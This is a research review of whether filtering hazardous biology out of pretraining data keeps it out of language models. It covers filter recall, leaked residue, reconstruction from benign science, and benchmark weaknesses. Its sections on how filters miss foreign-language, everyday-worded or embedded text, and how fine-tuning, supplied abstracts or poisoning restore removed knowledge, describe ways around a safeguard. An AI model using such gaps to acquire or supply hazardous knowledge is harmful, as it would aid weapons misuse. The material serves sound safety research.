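# Can filtered language models still acquire hazardous knowledge? Leaked text and reconstruction from benign science

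## What training-data filtering is meant to do and two ways it can fail

Pretraining data filtering removes text on a chosen subject from the corpus used to train a language model. Developers consider it mainly for subjects such as the biology and chemistry of weapons, where a knowledgeable model could help someone do serious harm. The reasoning is that a model that has never read about a subject should not know it. Filtering can fail in two ways. Some of the unwanted text may get past the filter, and a capable model may use the harmless science that the developer kept to work out part of what was removed.

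### Pretraining and why its results are hard to undo

A language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, when the developer trains it on a very large body of text. For current models, this is often more than ten trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually follows a little more probable. Nobody chooses which facts the model stores in this process. It tends to store whatever helps it predict the text, including facts about case law and virology.

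Later, in post-training, the developer teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Many developers also run classifiers that screen users' questions and the model's answers. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, by researchers at the AI company Anthropic and its partner AE Studio, points out that these measures restrict the model's output but leave its stored knowledge unchanged. An attacker may therefore still be able to extract that knowledge with a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the refusals. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, the attacker can also fine-tune it (train it further on their own text) and use it without any screening classifier.

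Machine unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model after training, and so far its results have been fragile. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) compared it with filtering on a small model of 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. Each version was then trained on biology until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on the full dataset from the start. This took 50 steps for the version treated with RMU, a leading unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal representation of a subject, and 325 steps for a model trained without the articles labelled as biology.

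In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats from the training data of larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters. They compared filtering with other methods, including circuit breaking, a post-training technique that disrupts a model's internal activity when it handles a forbidden topic. Fine-tuning the circuit-broken model on unrelated Wikipedia articles undid its effect, but the same fine-tuning did not improve the filtered models' performance on the topic. Even after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the removed subject, about 300 million tokens, the filtered models scored below the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that post-training rarely changes what a model has stored, so a little further training brings the old capability back.

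They also think filtering is better suited to blocking precise scientific knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents that a developer can hope to find. Filtering has done much less to prevent propensities such as using abusive language, which don't require precise knowledge.

### How a filter works

A filter uses a classifier to score how likely each piece of text is to belong to the unwanted subject, and the developer discards text that scores above a threshold. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used a small language model to score every document in the corpus, dropped those above a set score and trained new models from scratch on the rest. O'Brien and colleagues first ran a check that needs less compute, keeping any document with fewer than two specialist terms from a list of about 6,000. Roughly nine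 in ten documents passed this check, and only the rest went to a classifier. The two stages together added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

Filters can also work on single tokens. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of a web page that praises a water-saving greenhouse and mentions E. coli and salmonella in passing. A document filter has to keep or drop the whole page, while a token filter can blank out only the few words about disease, or let the model read them without taking a training signal from them.

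Rathi and Radford wanted models to learn biology but not medicine. In the field's vocabulary, medicine is the *forget domain*, the subject the developer wants the model not to learn, and everything else is the *retain domain*. Biology is in the retain domain but closely related to medicine, so biology texts are *adjacent text*, which is harmless and worth keeping but similar to what the filter is meant to remove.

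Suppose a corpus holds 10,000 documents, 500 of them medical, and a filter removes 600 documents, of which 450 are medical. Its *recall*, the share of the unwanted text that it catches, is 450 out of 500, or 90%. Its *precision*, the share of the removed text that is unwanted, is 450 out of 600, or 75%. The filter has missed 50 medical documents and removed 150 harmless ones, many of them probably biology. If the developer lowers the threshold for removal, the filter might catch 490 of the medical documents but remove 1,000 documents in total, which raises recall to 98% and lowers precision to 49%. Every filter has this tradeoff, though a better classifier keeps more precision at the same recall.

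EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that took part in the work of O'Brien and colleagues, was more worried after the work about removing too little data than too much. It explains in its blog post *Deep Ignorance*, which shares the paper's title, that the term list alone removed around a tenth of the training data, while scores on most benchmarks of general ability barely changed.

To see whether a filter has worked, researchers often measure *loss*, the error in a model's predictions of text. The loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, measured in nats. If that probability is one half, the loss is 0.69 nats; if it is one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6. Rathi and Radford averaged the loss separately over medical papers, biology papers and papers from unrelated fields. They wanted a high loss on the medical papers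 and a low one on the others. They also converted the medical loss into a *compute slowdown*, which is the filtered model's training compute divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same medical loss.

Loss takes little compute to measure and works even on very small models, but it only indirectly shows what a model can do. Shilov and colleagues checked whether a few wildly mispredicted words were raising the average while the model predicted the rest of the biology text well. They found that the error was spread broadly across the text, but they still caution that loss may not match performance on real tasks.

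Several developers report filtering of this kind but give few details. According to the model card for its 2025 open-weight model, quoted in Fortune (2025), OpenAI filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers a current model, mentions filtering for "quality and safety" but names no hazardous subject. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing explicit material and personal data, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. Makers of biological models filter sequences instead of text. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants.

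### Residue and reconstruction

The fifty medical documents in the example are *residue*, meaning text on the forget domain that the filter misses and the model therefore trains on. Residue can also be part of a document. Shilov and colleagues expected Wikipedia articles filed under chemistry or medicine to contain a good deal of biology, and a filter that relies on article labels lets all of it through. Rathi and Radford recall a case from 2019, when Radford and others at OpenAI trained the early model GPT-2 on English documents and found that it had learned some basic French. The source was residue, in the form of short French quotations scattered through the English pages.

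In *reconstruction*, a model arrives at removed knowledge from text that the developer was right to keep. Suppose a model's training data contains no medical texts. It does contain a biochemistry text stating that an enzyme in the gut breaks down a certain compound, and a food chemistry text stating that grapefruit juice blocks this enzyme. Neither text is medical, so a perfect filter would keep both. Together, though, they imply that swallowing the compound with grapefruit juice leaves more of it in the blood, which is the main point of a well-known medical warning. The model might learn this connection during training or put the two facts together later, while reasoning about a question. Reasoning tends to leave a written trace, and Rathi and Radford expect that a model that has to reason at length about a removed subject would give output classifiers more to detect.

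When a filtered model answers a medical question correctly, it is hard to tell whether it inferred the answer or read it on a page the filter missed. Board games allow a cleaner test, because a program can determine with certainty whether a game contains a given situation. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained chess models only on games in which no king was ever in check. They then showed the models the first check from games the models had not seen. Among the legal replies, the models ranked the move actually played highest in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models trained on games with checks. The filtered games contained no checks, so this ability must have come from the rest of chess. But the ability was only partial, as Marosi and Antal found when they tested whether the models could tell legal replies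 from illegal ones, using pairs of positions in which the same two moves swap legality. The models trained without checks got both positions right in 65–78% of pairs, compared with 93–97% for the others.

Better classifiers reduce residue but do nothing to prevent reconstruction. A filter with perfect recall and precision would remove all medical text but keep every page of biochemistry and food chemistry, because perfect precision means removing nothing harmless. Greater precision may even make reconstruction somewhat easier, since it keeps related text that a cruder filter would remove by mistake. A developer who wants to hinder reconstruction has to remove harmless text on purpose, and it is hard to decide how much useful science to give up.

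Shilov and colleagues tested a version of that choice on Wikipedia. A weak filter removed only the articles labelled as biology, while a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The strict filter left the model with less knowledge of biology than the weak one did, but also with a worse grasp of the neighbouring sciences. It removed both biology hidden in articles with other labels and material from which the model could have inferred biology, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed to the gain.

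Today's classifiers flag text that contains knowledge of the forget domain, but developers want to remove text that makes the model better at it. Rathi and Radford draw this distinction and accept that some influential text may contain no forbidden knowledge. *DETER* (2026), a paper on suppressing a subject during pretraining, makes the same point more generally: a filter relies on an estimate of which documents teach the subject, which is only a proxy for what the model will learn from the documents that remain. Rathi and Radford suggest trying a filter that ranks documents by their measured influence. Such a filter could in principle catch the benign documents from which a model might reconstruct hazardous knowledge, but it would still delete useful science. Anthropic's researchers raise the possibility that some dangerous capabilities are too entangled with general knowledge for any method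 to separate cleanly.

Residue and reconstruction both concern what a model learns from its own training. An outsider can also supply the missing text, by fine-tuning the model on it or by placing it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered questions on the removed subject well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. This separate weakness would remain even if neither residue nor reconstruction were a problem.

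### Stand-in subjects, and the difference between facts and tasks

Almost none of the public experiments remove truly dangerous knowledge. They use a *proxy domain*, a safe subject that stands in for the hazardous one, such as medicine, Wikipedia biology, chess, or Spanish in a collection of English and Spanish children's stories. One reason is that a safe subject allows more openness, and EleutherAI notes that this let it be fairly transparent about its data and results. Another is that small models may have no dangerous capability for a filter to remove. Rathi and Radford could not train models large enough to show one, even without filtering. In artificial cases, researchers also know the right labels exactly, so Shilov and colleagues could hide a chosen percentage of the Spanish stories from their filter and observe the effect.

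Results from these proxy experiments may not carry over to hazardous knowledge. Biology made up 3.7% of the tokens in the Wikipedia experiment, which Shilov and colleagues think is probably more than a hazardous subject would occupy in a real corpus. Spanish also shares few words with English, whereas dangerous virology blends into ordinary virology. The sharpness of that boundary affects both how hard the classifier's task is and how much a model can infer from the remaining text. Researchers also disagree about whether filtering becomes more or less effective as models grow, and most of the proxy experiments used small models.

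The experiments mostly measure knowledge of facts. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a set of about 1,200 multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Random guessing scores 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so they also built a stricter version without the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Chen and colleagues used questions from the same family of tests. Their filter cut accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed a third of the model's small lead over random guessing.

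Carrying out a task takes more than recalling facts. O'Brien and colleagues state that WMDP-Bio does not measure a model's ability to help with a biological attack, which may also require work with images and software tools. A model that passes the quiz could still be useless in a laboratory. The more worrying error for a filter is that a model could fail the quiz and still help with an attack. The classifier picks out text by the facts it contains, and the quiz asks for facts of the same kind. Neither has much to do with the general skills a task also needs, such as planning an experiment or working out why one failed. A model can learn those skills from adjacent text that no filter is meant to remove.

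## Three views of how far filtering can be trusted

Even researchers who favour filtering recommend combining it with other safeguards. Opinions differ on how much protection a filter gives and how long it lasts. Some think a filter leaves a real gap in a model's knowledge, and that the gap widens as models grow. Others worry that the text a filter misses will eventually be enough to close the gap, or that a capable model will infer the missing knowledge from ordinary science.

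### A gap that widens as models grow

O'Brien and colleagues start with open-weight models, which developers can't recall after release and whose refusals an attacker can train away. A model that never learned a subject has little to reveal even after its refusals are removed. Stephen Casper, a co-author, put this strongly in a University of Oxford announcement (2025), saying the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

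The next premise is that filtering has a greater effect as models grow. Rathi and Radford compared filtered and unfiltered models of increasing size. Larger models of both kinds were better at predicting medical text, but the filtered ones improved more slowly and fell further behind. If that trend continues, filtering will hold back the largest models most, which are the ones developers have most reason to worry about.

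Rathi and Radford also argue that a filter doesn't need a very accurate classifier. A developer with a poor one can set the threshold low enough to remove nearly all the medical text, along with a great deal of harmless text. A large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what remains, because larger models need fewer examples. However, aggressive filtering made their models worse overall. A model that can learn biology from fewer pages can also learn medicine from fewer pages, so the strategy works only if the filter leaves far more biology than medicine.

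Rathi and Radford found evidence against an older objection to filtering, that a model has to know a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. In their medical test, models whose medical tokens they had removed refused medical questions more often than the unfiltered model did after the same refusal training, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The researchers think the model only has to tell familiar material from unfamiliar, which is fairly easy. Filtering whole documents worked less well, and the resulting models refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

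Casper's statement goes further than the paper, in which O'Brien and colleagues report only "substantial resistance" to further training. They also found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and they call filtering a promising layer of defence. Rathi and Radford likewise suggest that a developer could give the public a filtered model and give vetted users a fully capable one. They expect that the developer could train the missing material back in fairly efficiently, while an attacker would still find it expensive. This more modest position only requires filtering to make misuse considerably harder, and the evidence for it is much better than for Casper's.

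### Small residues that may become enough

Shilov and colleagues agree that filtering resists tampering better than unlearning does, but they doubt whether classifiers can keep up with the models. A pretraining corpus is too large for anyone to label carefully, so some hazardous text is likely to get through. Larger models also learn more from each example, so a later model might learn a good deal from leaked text that has very little effect on today's.

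Shilov and colleagues cite evidence from data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in a training corpus to change a model's behaviour. In a 2025 study, Souly and colleagues found that the number of planted samples an attacker needs stays roughly constant as models grow. Shilov and colleagues infer that larger models will need more accurate classifiers for the same level of protection.

That inference depends on the corpus growing along with the model. Suppose a model of any size needs at least 500 hazardous documents in its training data to learn a dangerous skill. If a corpus contains 10,000 such documents, a filter with 99% recall leaves 100. If the developer then trains a larger model on a corpus ten times the size, with the same mix of subjects, the same filter leaves 1,000. To get back to 100, the developer needs 99.9% recall.

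If the corpus stayed the same size, the argument for a better filter would depend entirely on larger models needing fewer examples of the hazardous subject to become dangerous. A poisoning result in which the number of examples needed stays constant does not establish that.

Rathi and Radford's experiments are some evidence against this worry, at least for small models. Their larger models trained on more text, so more medical text must have slipped past the filter, yet the gap widened. They accept that the trend could reverse, which they call "U-shaped" scaling, if a sufficiently capable model can master a subject from a few leaked samples. They would still want the filter even then, because the model's long reasoning would give output classifiers more to detect. But this only helps a developer who runs the model on its own servers, since someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can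 run it without monitoring.

Shilov and colleagues propose selective gradient masking, a method that tolerates mistakes by the classifier. The developer reserves a small set of the model's parameters for the hazardous subject. Text that the classifier labels as hazardous changes only those parameters during training, and afterwards the developer sets them to zero.

The method's main attraction is that it removes much of what the model learns from hazardous text the classifier misses. This text can change any parameter, but once the reserved parameters have specialised in the subject, it mostly changes those, and they are later set to zero. In tests with Spanish as the unwanted subject, a smaller share of this knowledge ended up in the other parameters as the models got larger. That is encouraging, but the largest of these models had only 64 million parameters, and the method also makes training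 on everything else somewhat less efficient. It is also unclear whether the method would help against reconstruction.

### Knowledge that ordinary science implies

Suppose a developer deleted every statement of a hazardous fact. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, ask whether a model could still infer the fact from hints scattered across other documents, such as descriptions of standard laboratory protocols. They also ask whether it could do so without writing out its reasoning, which would make the inference hard to monitor.

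In experiments on harmless puzzles, Treutlein and colleagues showed that models can sometimes draw a conclusion from facts in separate training documents, with none of those facts in the prompt. This is called *out-of-context reasoning*. In one experiment, a model trained only on distances between an unnamed city and known cities could identify the unnamed city as Paris. They found the ability unreliable, particularly when smaller models had to learn complex structures, and left open how much it mattered in practice for the models of the time.

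A further argument is that developers can't remove a model's ability to reconstruct hazardous knowledge without making the model much less useful to scientists. A user can describe what a forbidden device or substance does, without naming it, and ask the model to design something that does the same. To prevent this, a developer would have to delete the underlying physics and chemistry or weaken the model's general ability to solve problems. On this argument, the parts of the network that would rebuild hazardous knowledge are the same parts that help a chemist design a drug, so a filter can't remove one use and leave the other.

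How worrying this is depends on how much the model has to work out. Reinventing a technology from first principles is close to original research. The model has much less to do if the pieces are already in the corpus, scattered through engineering textbooks, reports of experiments, news stories and even fiction. Its general reasoning might be good enough to put those pieces together long before it is good enough to reinvent the technology.

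The argument shows that a filter can't rule out reconstruction, but not that reconstruction will usually succeed. The people who first developed hazardous technologies also worked from earlier science, but they had laboratories and could learn from failed attempts. Without the relevant documents, a model that reasons very well about chemistry might still be unable to work out a fact that people discovered only by experiment.

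Marosi and Antal provide the best evidence that filtering delays a capability. They withheld the training signal for particular skills, in subjects from chess to web text, and compared models that had made equal progress on everything else. That general progress partly made up for the missing examples. When they later supplied the examples, models that had made more general progress needed fewer of them to acquire the skill.

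Even if filtering only delays a skill, the delay can be long. A model of molecular strings trained without the symbols that close a ring almost never closed one correctly until examples with those symbols were restored. General progress had prepared it to learn the skill quickly, but it couldn't yet perform it. That difference could matter a great deal if nobody supplies the missing text.

### Which of these can be true together

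The gap between filtered and unfiltered models can widen even if filtering only delays a dangerous capability. Suppose an unfiltered model scores 50 on a test of a dangerous skill and a filtered one scores 30. In the next generation, the unfiltered model scores 90 and the filtered one scores 50. The gap has doubled from 20 points to 40, but the new filtered model is as capable as the old unfiltered one. If a score of 50 is enough to help with an attack, the filter has delayed that help by one generation.

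Marosi and Antal derive both trends from the same relations. Their *corpus support* measures how much the rest of the training data contributes to a skill, in units of what the skill's own examples add. It falls as a model progresses because the skill's own examples come to matter more by comparison, so a model without them falls further behind a model that has them. The same general progress also means the skill takes less training to acquire once the examples return. Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering becomes more effective with scale is therefore compatible with Marosi and Antal's conclusion that filtering only delays learning the skill. A large compute slowdown alone thus doesn't show that a model is safe to release.

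The worry about residue is also compatible with a gap that widens over the range of model sizes tested so far. Rathi and Radford themselves allow that filtering might grow more effective up to some model size and less effective beyond it. The two positions conflict only when someone extends the existing trend to much larger models.

Leaked text and reconstruction could both affect the same model, and each could make the other worse. The model might infer most of a subject from text on related topics and find the few facts it couldn't infer in passages that the filter missed.

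Casper's claim is the one that cannot be true if filtered models can reconstruct hazardous knowledge from benign science. If ordinary science implies part of what the developer removed, a filtered model has some basis for acquiring it.

### Five questions that divide them

1. **How much hazardous text gets past the filter?** Developers can estimate a classifier's recall only against labels that somebody has produced, often with another model. Rathi and Radford measured their classifier's errors against labels of this kind. If both models overlook the same sort of passage, the residue is larger than the estimate suggests.

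2. **How much of it is enough?** A few leaked pages might contain the one procedure an attacker lacks, or they might repeat facts that do no good without years of training. The answer probably differs from one capability to another. An average measure such as loss could hide a small leak that matters.

3. **Do the results on data poisoning carry over?** Poisoners write their text to have an effect on the model, and they succeed if its behaviour changes in the way they want. The authors of a leaked paper had no such aim, and understanding a scientific subject takes many connected facts. If the constant number that Souly and colleagues found applies to knowledge as well, Shilov and colleagues are right that filters must keep improving as corpora grow. Otherwise their case needs separate evidence about how models learn subjects from rare text.

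4. **What can a model infer from the text that remains?** Distances to known cities are enough to fix the position of an unknown one. It is much less clear that general biology fixes the details of a hazardous procedure in the same way. People who expect reconstruction need to show that it works where the missing facts are numerous and came from experiments, while people who trust filters need tests hard enough to reveal it.

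5. **What does scale do to the answers?** Growth could widen the gap between filtered and unfiltered models, raise what filtered models can do, and lower the amount of missing text they need, all at the same time. A developer deciding whether to release an open-weight model needs to know the last two as well as the first. Most of the published comparisons measure the first, on models far smaller than the ones that raise the concern.

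## How much hazardous text passes a filter

Finding every hazardous document left in a pretraining corpus after filtering would take far too long, so researchers use two indirect measures. They run the filter on already labelled documents, and they test how well a model trained on the remaining text answers questions about the removed subject. O'Brien and colleagues did both. Their filter caught 98% of the labelled documents, though it probably did worse on ordinary web pages. Filtering removed about half of the models' accuracy above random guessing on one form of test and nearly all of it on another.

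### A word list and a classifier

WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice quiz on threat-related biology, has a companion collection of 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects. O'Brien and colleagues used these papers as examples of what to remove. They asked a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to pick out technical terms from about 15,000 of the papers and then to confirm that each term on its own pointed to biological risk. To exclude terms that were too common in ordinary biology, they kept only those for which threat-related papers accounted for at least 40% of appearances. The resulting blocklist had 6,178 entries, and they flagged any document containing two or more of them as potentially hazardous.

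ModernBERT, a small classifier, could then check the suspect documents again. The researchers trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents, including general biology papers and ordinary web pages. It processed long documents in chunks and flagged the whole document if any chunk scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. They set the threshold this low because they preferred removing harmless text to missing hazardous text. With a threshold of 0.5, the two stages together removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents.

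Each 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from about 410 million web documents. The last 50 billion, in a phase called annealing, contained a larger share of scientific papers and question-and-answer material. A "strong" filter removed every suspect document without using the classifier, cutting 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. A "weak" filter did the same in pretraining but kept suspect annealing documents that the classifier cleared, so it removed 4.96% of the annealing documents.

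The researchers replaced the removed text with suspect documents that the classifier had cleared, so that the model still trained on a similar amount of science. O'Brien considers this kind of replacement important because extra general biology preserved most of the harmless knowledge that the model would otherwise have lost through filtering.

### Where the 98% comes from

In this work, the blocklist alone has 44% precision at 98% recall, though Shilov and colleagues cite those figures as the classifier's. The classifier can only clear documents that the blocklist has flagged, so adding it saves some harmless text but can't catch anything the blocklist missed. The two stages together therefore have a recall of at most 98% on the same test.

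The test used about 30,000 documents, of which roughly 10,800 were threat-related. About 2,400 of these were original papers, and 7,300 were versions that a language model had rewritten as lectures, articles or exams. Only the remaining 1,000 or so came from the web, and O'Brien and colleagues had drawn them from documents the blocklist had already flagged, so it could not miss any of them. Published recall was 98.02% without the web documents and 98.21% with them, which works out at about 194 missed documents in both cases. The 98% therefore measures how well terms taken from scientific papers find similar papers and rewritten versions of them. The blocklist may do much worse on web pages that discuss the same subjects in other words.

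The precision figure doesn't carry over to a real corpus either, because precision falls when the target is rarer, and more than a third of the test documents were threat-related, far more than on the web. The weak filter removed documents in the annealing data that failed both of its stages, including a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopedia article about a cancelled basketball tournament, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering.

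These numbers still allow a rough estimate of how many threat-related documents got through. Llama labelled about 75,000 of the web documents that the blocklist had flagged, and classified 11% of them as threat-related. If those documents were typical, the blocklist removed about 4 million threat-related documents from the pretraining corpus, or 1% of the total. A miss rate of 1.8% would mean that about 70,000 more got through. The true number could be far higher if the blocklist misses a larger share of threat-related web pages, or lower if Llama labelled too many documents as threat-related.

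O'Brien and colleagues inferred from their models' low quiz scores that the filters had caught enough hazardous text. They did not measure the filters' accuracy on the corpus itself, because labelling enough documents was too difficult.

### What the filtered models still knew

That inference is only as reliable as the WMDP-Bio quiz, and a model can do fairly well on it just by picking the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two corrected sets of questions.

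To make the "robust" set, they showed three language models the answer options without the questions, then removed the 405 of 1,273 questions for which all three chose correctly, leaving 868. If the models had guessed independently at random, all three would have been correct on about 20.

In the "cloze" set, the researchers test each answer option separately. They compute the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the question, adjust for the option's length, and count the highest-scoring option as the model's choice. This works for 1,076 of the questions. The rest only make sense with the options side by side, for example because one option is "both A and C".

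| Training data | Robust set | Cloze set | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter (blocklist only) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter (classifier used in annealing) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Classifier used in both phases | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

Random guessing scores about 25% on both biology sets. The filtered models scored within two points of that on the cloze set, a difference that chance alone could produce on a thousand questions. On the robust set, they beat guessing by about half as much as the unfiltered model did. That advantage could come from hazardous text the filter missed, inference from benign science, or test-taking skill.

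Test-taking skill probably explains part of the filtered models' scores. The robust set leaves out a question only if all three models guessed the answer without seeing the question, so it still contains questions that one or two of them could guess. The published scores imply that Llama 3.3 70B got about a third of the remaining questions right without seeing them, which is close to how the filtered models scored when they could see the questions. But Llama is about ten times larger, and some of its guesses may have drawn on biology it had learned, so the filtered models would probably guess less well.

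A failed experiment also suggests that better test-taking can raise scores. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on threat-related papers in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had replaced facts with falsehoods, hoping to make the models more ignorant, but the models' scores often rose. False statements shouldn't teach correct answers, so the researchers suspect that text resembling biology writing made the models better at exploiting cues in the questions.

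Removing easily guessed questions may also work less well for stronger models. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, started with an exam for Ukrainian judges and removed the questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 could answer from the options alone. When shown only the options for the remaining questions, Haiku scored 20%, which is below chance, but GPT-5.6 scored 52%. Only four of the models Ovcharov tested could still guess the answers to a large extent, and all four were recent and capable. The robust set may therefore still be too easy for a large model to guess, even if it is fairly hard for a small one.

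Guessing from the options can take knowledge. In Ovcharov's exam, a wrong option may describe a rule that appears in no law, and a model has to know some law to notice. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, treats bypassing the question as a more serious problem than working out the question from the options and then answering it. On the 405 questions that O'Brien and colleagues excluded as too easy to guess, the unfiltered model scored 73%, the weakly filtered model 57%, and the strongly filtered model 49%. Filtering evidently removed some of the knowledge that made these questions easy.

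Part of the remainder may be ordinary biology. According to *SHRED* (2026), a paper on machine unlearning, the papers released with the WMDP quizzes do not cover every concept in the questions, so a blocklist drawn from those papers could miss text on the missing concepts. Some of that text would be hazardous residue, but some of the questions are barely about threats. One sample question is about which viral vector can deliver genes to both dividing and non-dividing cells, a standard topic in gene therapy. A model that learned this from a textbook would not have trained on hazardous text or reconstructed it.

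The researchers also checked whether the filtered models scored lower only because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions in training. They trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on about 99,000 more documents in this format, after removing any that the blocklist flagged. Both models gained about two points on the robust set, and the gap between them stayed at about ten points. Unfamiliarity with the format therefore doesn't explain the effect of filtering.

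We can't tell from this how much each source contributes to the remainder. The cloze scores suggest that the filtered models could rarely pick the correct answer without comparing the options, which fits test-taking better than a large leak. But a model with partial knowledge may also need to compare the options, just as a person may recognise a name they couldn't recall. A useful check would be to hide the questions from the filtered models too and see how much of their 34% or 35% remains.

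The unfiltered model was also not very capable. O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it passed 50% on the full quiz, and it finished at 53%. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is similar in size but was trained on far more text, scored 72%. A more capable model might have learned more from the same leaked text.

### Facts supplied in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well the filtered models could use facts supplied in the prompt. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of threat-related papers. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. The filtered models scored near chance without the abstract, but when given it they did almost as well as the unfiltered model. In their blog post, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the small remaining gap may reflect background knowledge that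 the unfiltered model could combine with the abstract.

The general biology left in the corpus was therefore enough for the models to follow a specialist abstract. This is a problem if the model can search the web, because it can fetch the pages that the filter kept out of its training. The researchers point out that an attacker could search for the same pages without the model, so the model might add little. But it could still help a good deal if the attacker can find the pages but not understand them.

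Adding circuit breaking after training made the models worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model on the removed subject and put the abstract in the prompt.

A developer that runs the model on its own servers could benefit from the same ability by giving only trusted researchers access to a database of the removed material.

### A classifier that did well only on invented text

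Chen and colleagues wanted to filter text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but had no labelled documents to test a classifier on, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the harmless examples by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions. The harmful examples were answers to WMDP questions from a version of the same model built to comply with every request.

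The researchers tried six methods. The simplest searched for the names of dangerous items, and another scored documents by the words and word pairs they contained. A third compared an ordinary model with a "canary" model specialised in harmful text, and treated a document as probably harmful if the canary predicted it much better. The other three used a language model to classify documents, either by prompting it with written rules or by fine-tuning it on labelled examples.

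Sonnet with written rules had the highest F1 score, 0.96. F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. But Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues used a much smaller fine-tuned model that scored 0.94.

Chen and colleagues also tried combining the two in a two-step filter. The model trained on the resulting corpus did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model trained with no filter, even though Sonnet had been the better judge of the test documents. An excellent test score therefore failed to predict whether the filter would work. They think real documents may have been too different from the invented ones.

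Filtering with the small fine-tuned model alone left two thirds of the unfiltered model's lead over random guessing, a modest effect for a filter with an F1 of 0.94. Either the filter missed much more real text than invented text, or most of the remaining score came from other sources, as in the study by O'Brien and colleagues. Chen and colleagues looked through some of the flagged documents and found that they matched what they wanted to remove, which is a check on precision. To check recall, they would have had to look for hazardous text among the documents that the filter let through.

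### What filters miss

Some hazardous text survives filtering because it is a small part of a harmless document. The blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues did not flag documents with fewer than two listed terms, so a few sentences of hazardous detail could survive on a long page about something else. Their classifier reads documents in chunks, but this helps only if the blocklist sends the page to the classifier. Rathi and Radford designed their token filters to catch such passages.

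A filter can also miss text in other languages. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, measured how much foreign text remained in six supposedly English corpora. About 0.22% of C4, a web corpus filtered with a classifier to keep only English pages, was still in other languages. Each of the six corpora contained an estimated 300,000 to 406 million foreign tokens. Most of the foreign lines Blevins and Zettlemoyer checked by hand contained no English, but others had foreign dialogue or phrases inside English text.

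Blevins and Zettlemoyer's measuring tool also made mistakes. When they checked lines it had labelled as foreign in a corpus of stories, more than a quarter were English, often snippets of dialogue in non-standard spelling. They concluded that removing all foreign text from a large web corpus is probably impossible. Hazardous biology is harder to recognise than a foreign language, so a filter for it is unlikely to do better.

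O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier on English documents and took their blocklist from English papers, so their filter is particularly weak on text in other languages. A German virology article might contain some of the same virus names and abbreviations, but many of its other terms would be different. The filter also wrongly removed a set of French translation exercises that included a passage about monitoring droughts.

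A filter can also miss hazardous text that is worded unusually. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so the researchers had a language model rewrite the papers as lecture transcripts, news articles and exams because they worried that the same knowledge could appear in those forms. But the rewritten papers may keep much of the original vocabulary, so the filter could still miss a forum post that describes the same procedure in everyday words. The blocklist also leaves out terms that are common in general biology, so a hazardous passage that uses only those terms would get past it.

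A filter's misses may be spread unevenly across a subject. A filter with 98% recall could catch everything on 49 of 50 equally common topics and nothing on the last, because nobody included that topic among the examples. The model would then have all the available text on one topic, which could be much more useful to an attacker than a few stray pages on each. *DETER* does not determine experimentally how much such missed subdomains matter.

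The text that teaches a model most about a hazardous subject may not look hazardous. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that neither the wording nor the meaning of a training text reliably predicts its influence on a model. Bergson is software for data attribution, which estimates how a model's behaviour would change without a particular training text.

Researchers took the strongly filtered model of O'Brien and colleagues, trained it on a mixture that was 85% threat-related papers, and estimated how much each token had helped it with the robust questions. They then repeated the training without the most influential 10% of tokens. The model's loss on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed 10% of tokens at random, so a small part of the text accounted for much of the model's improvement. But most of the training text was threat-related,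 so the experiment doesn't show how much a model learns from harmless-looking pages.

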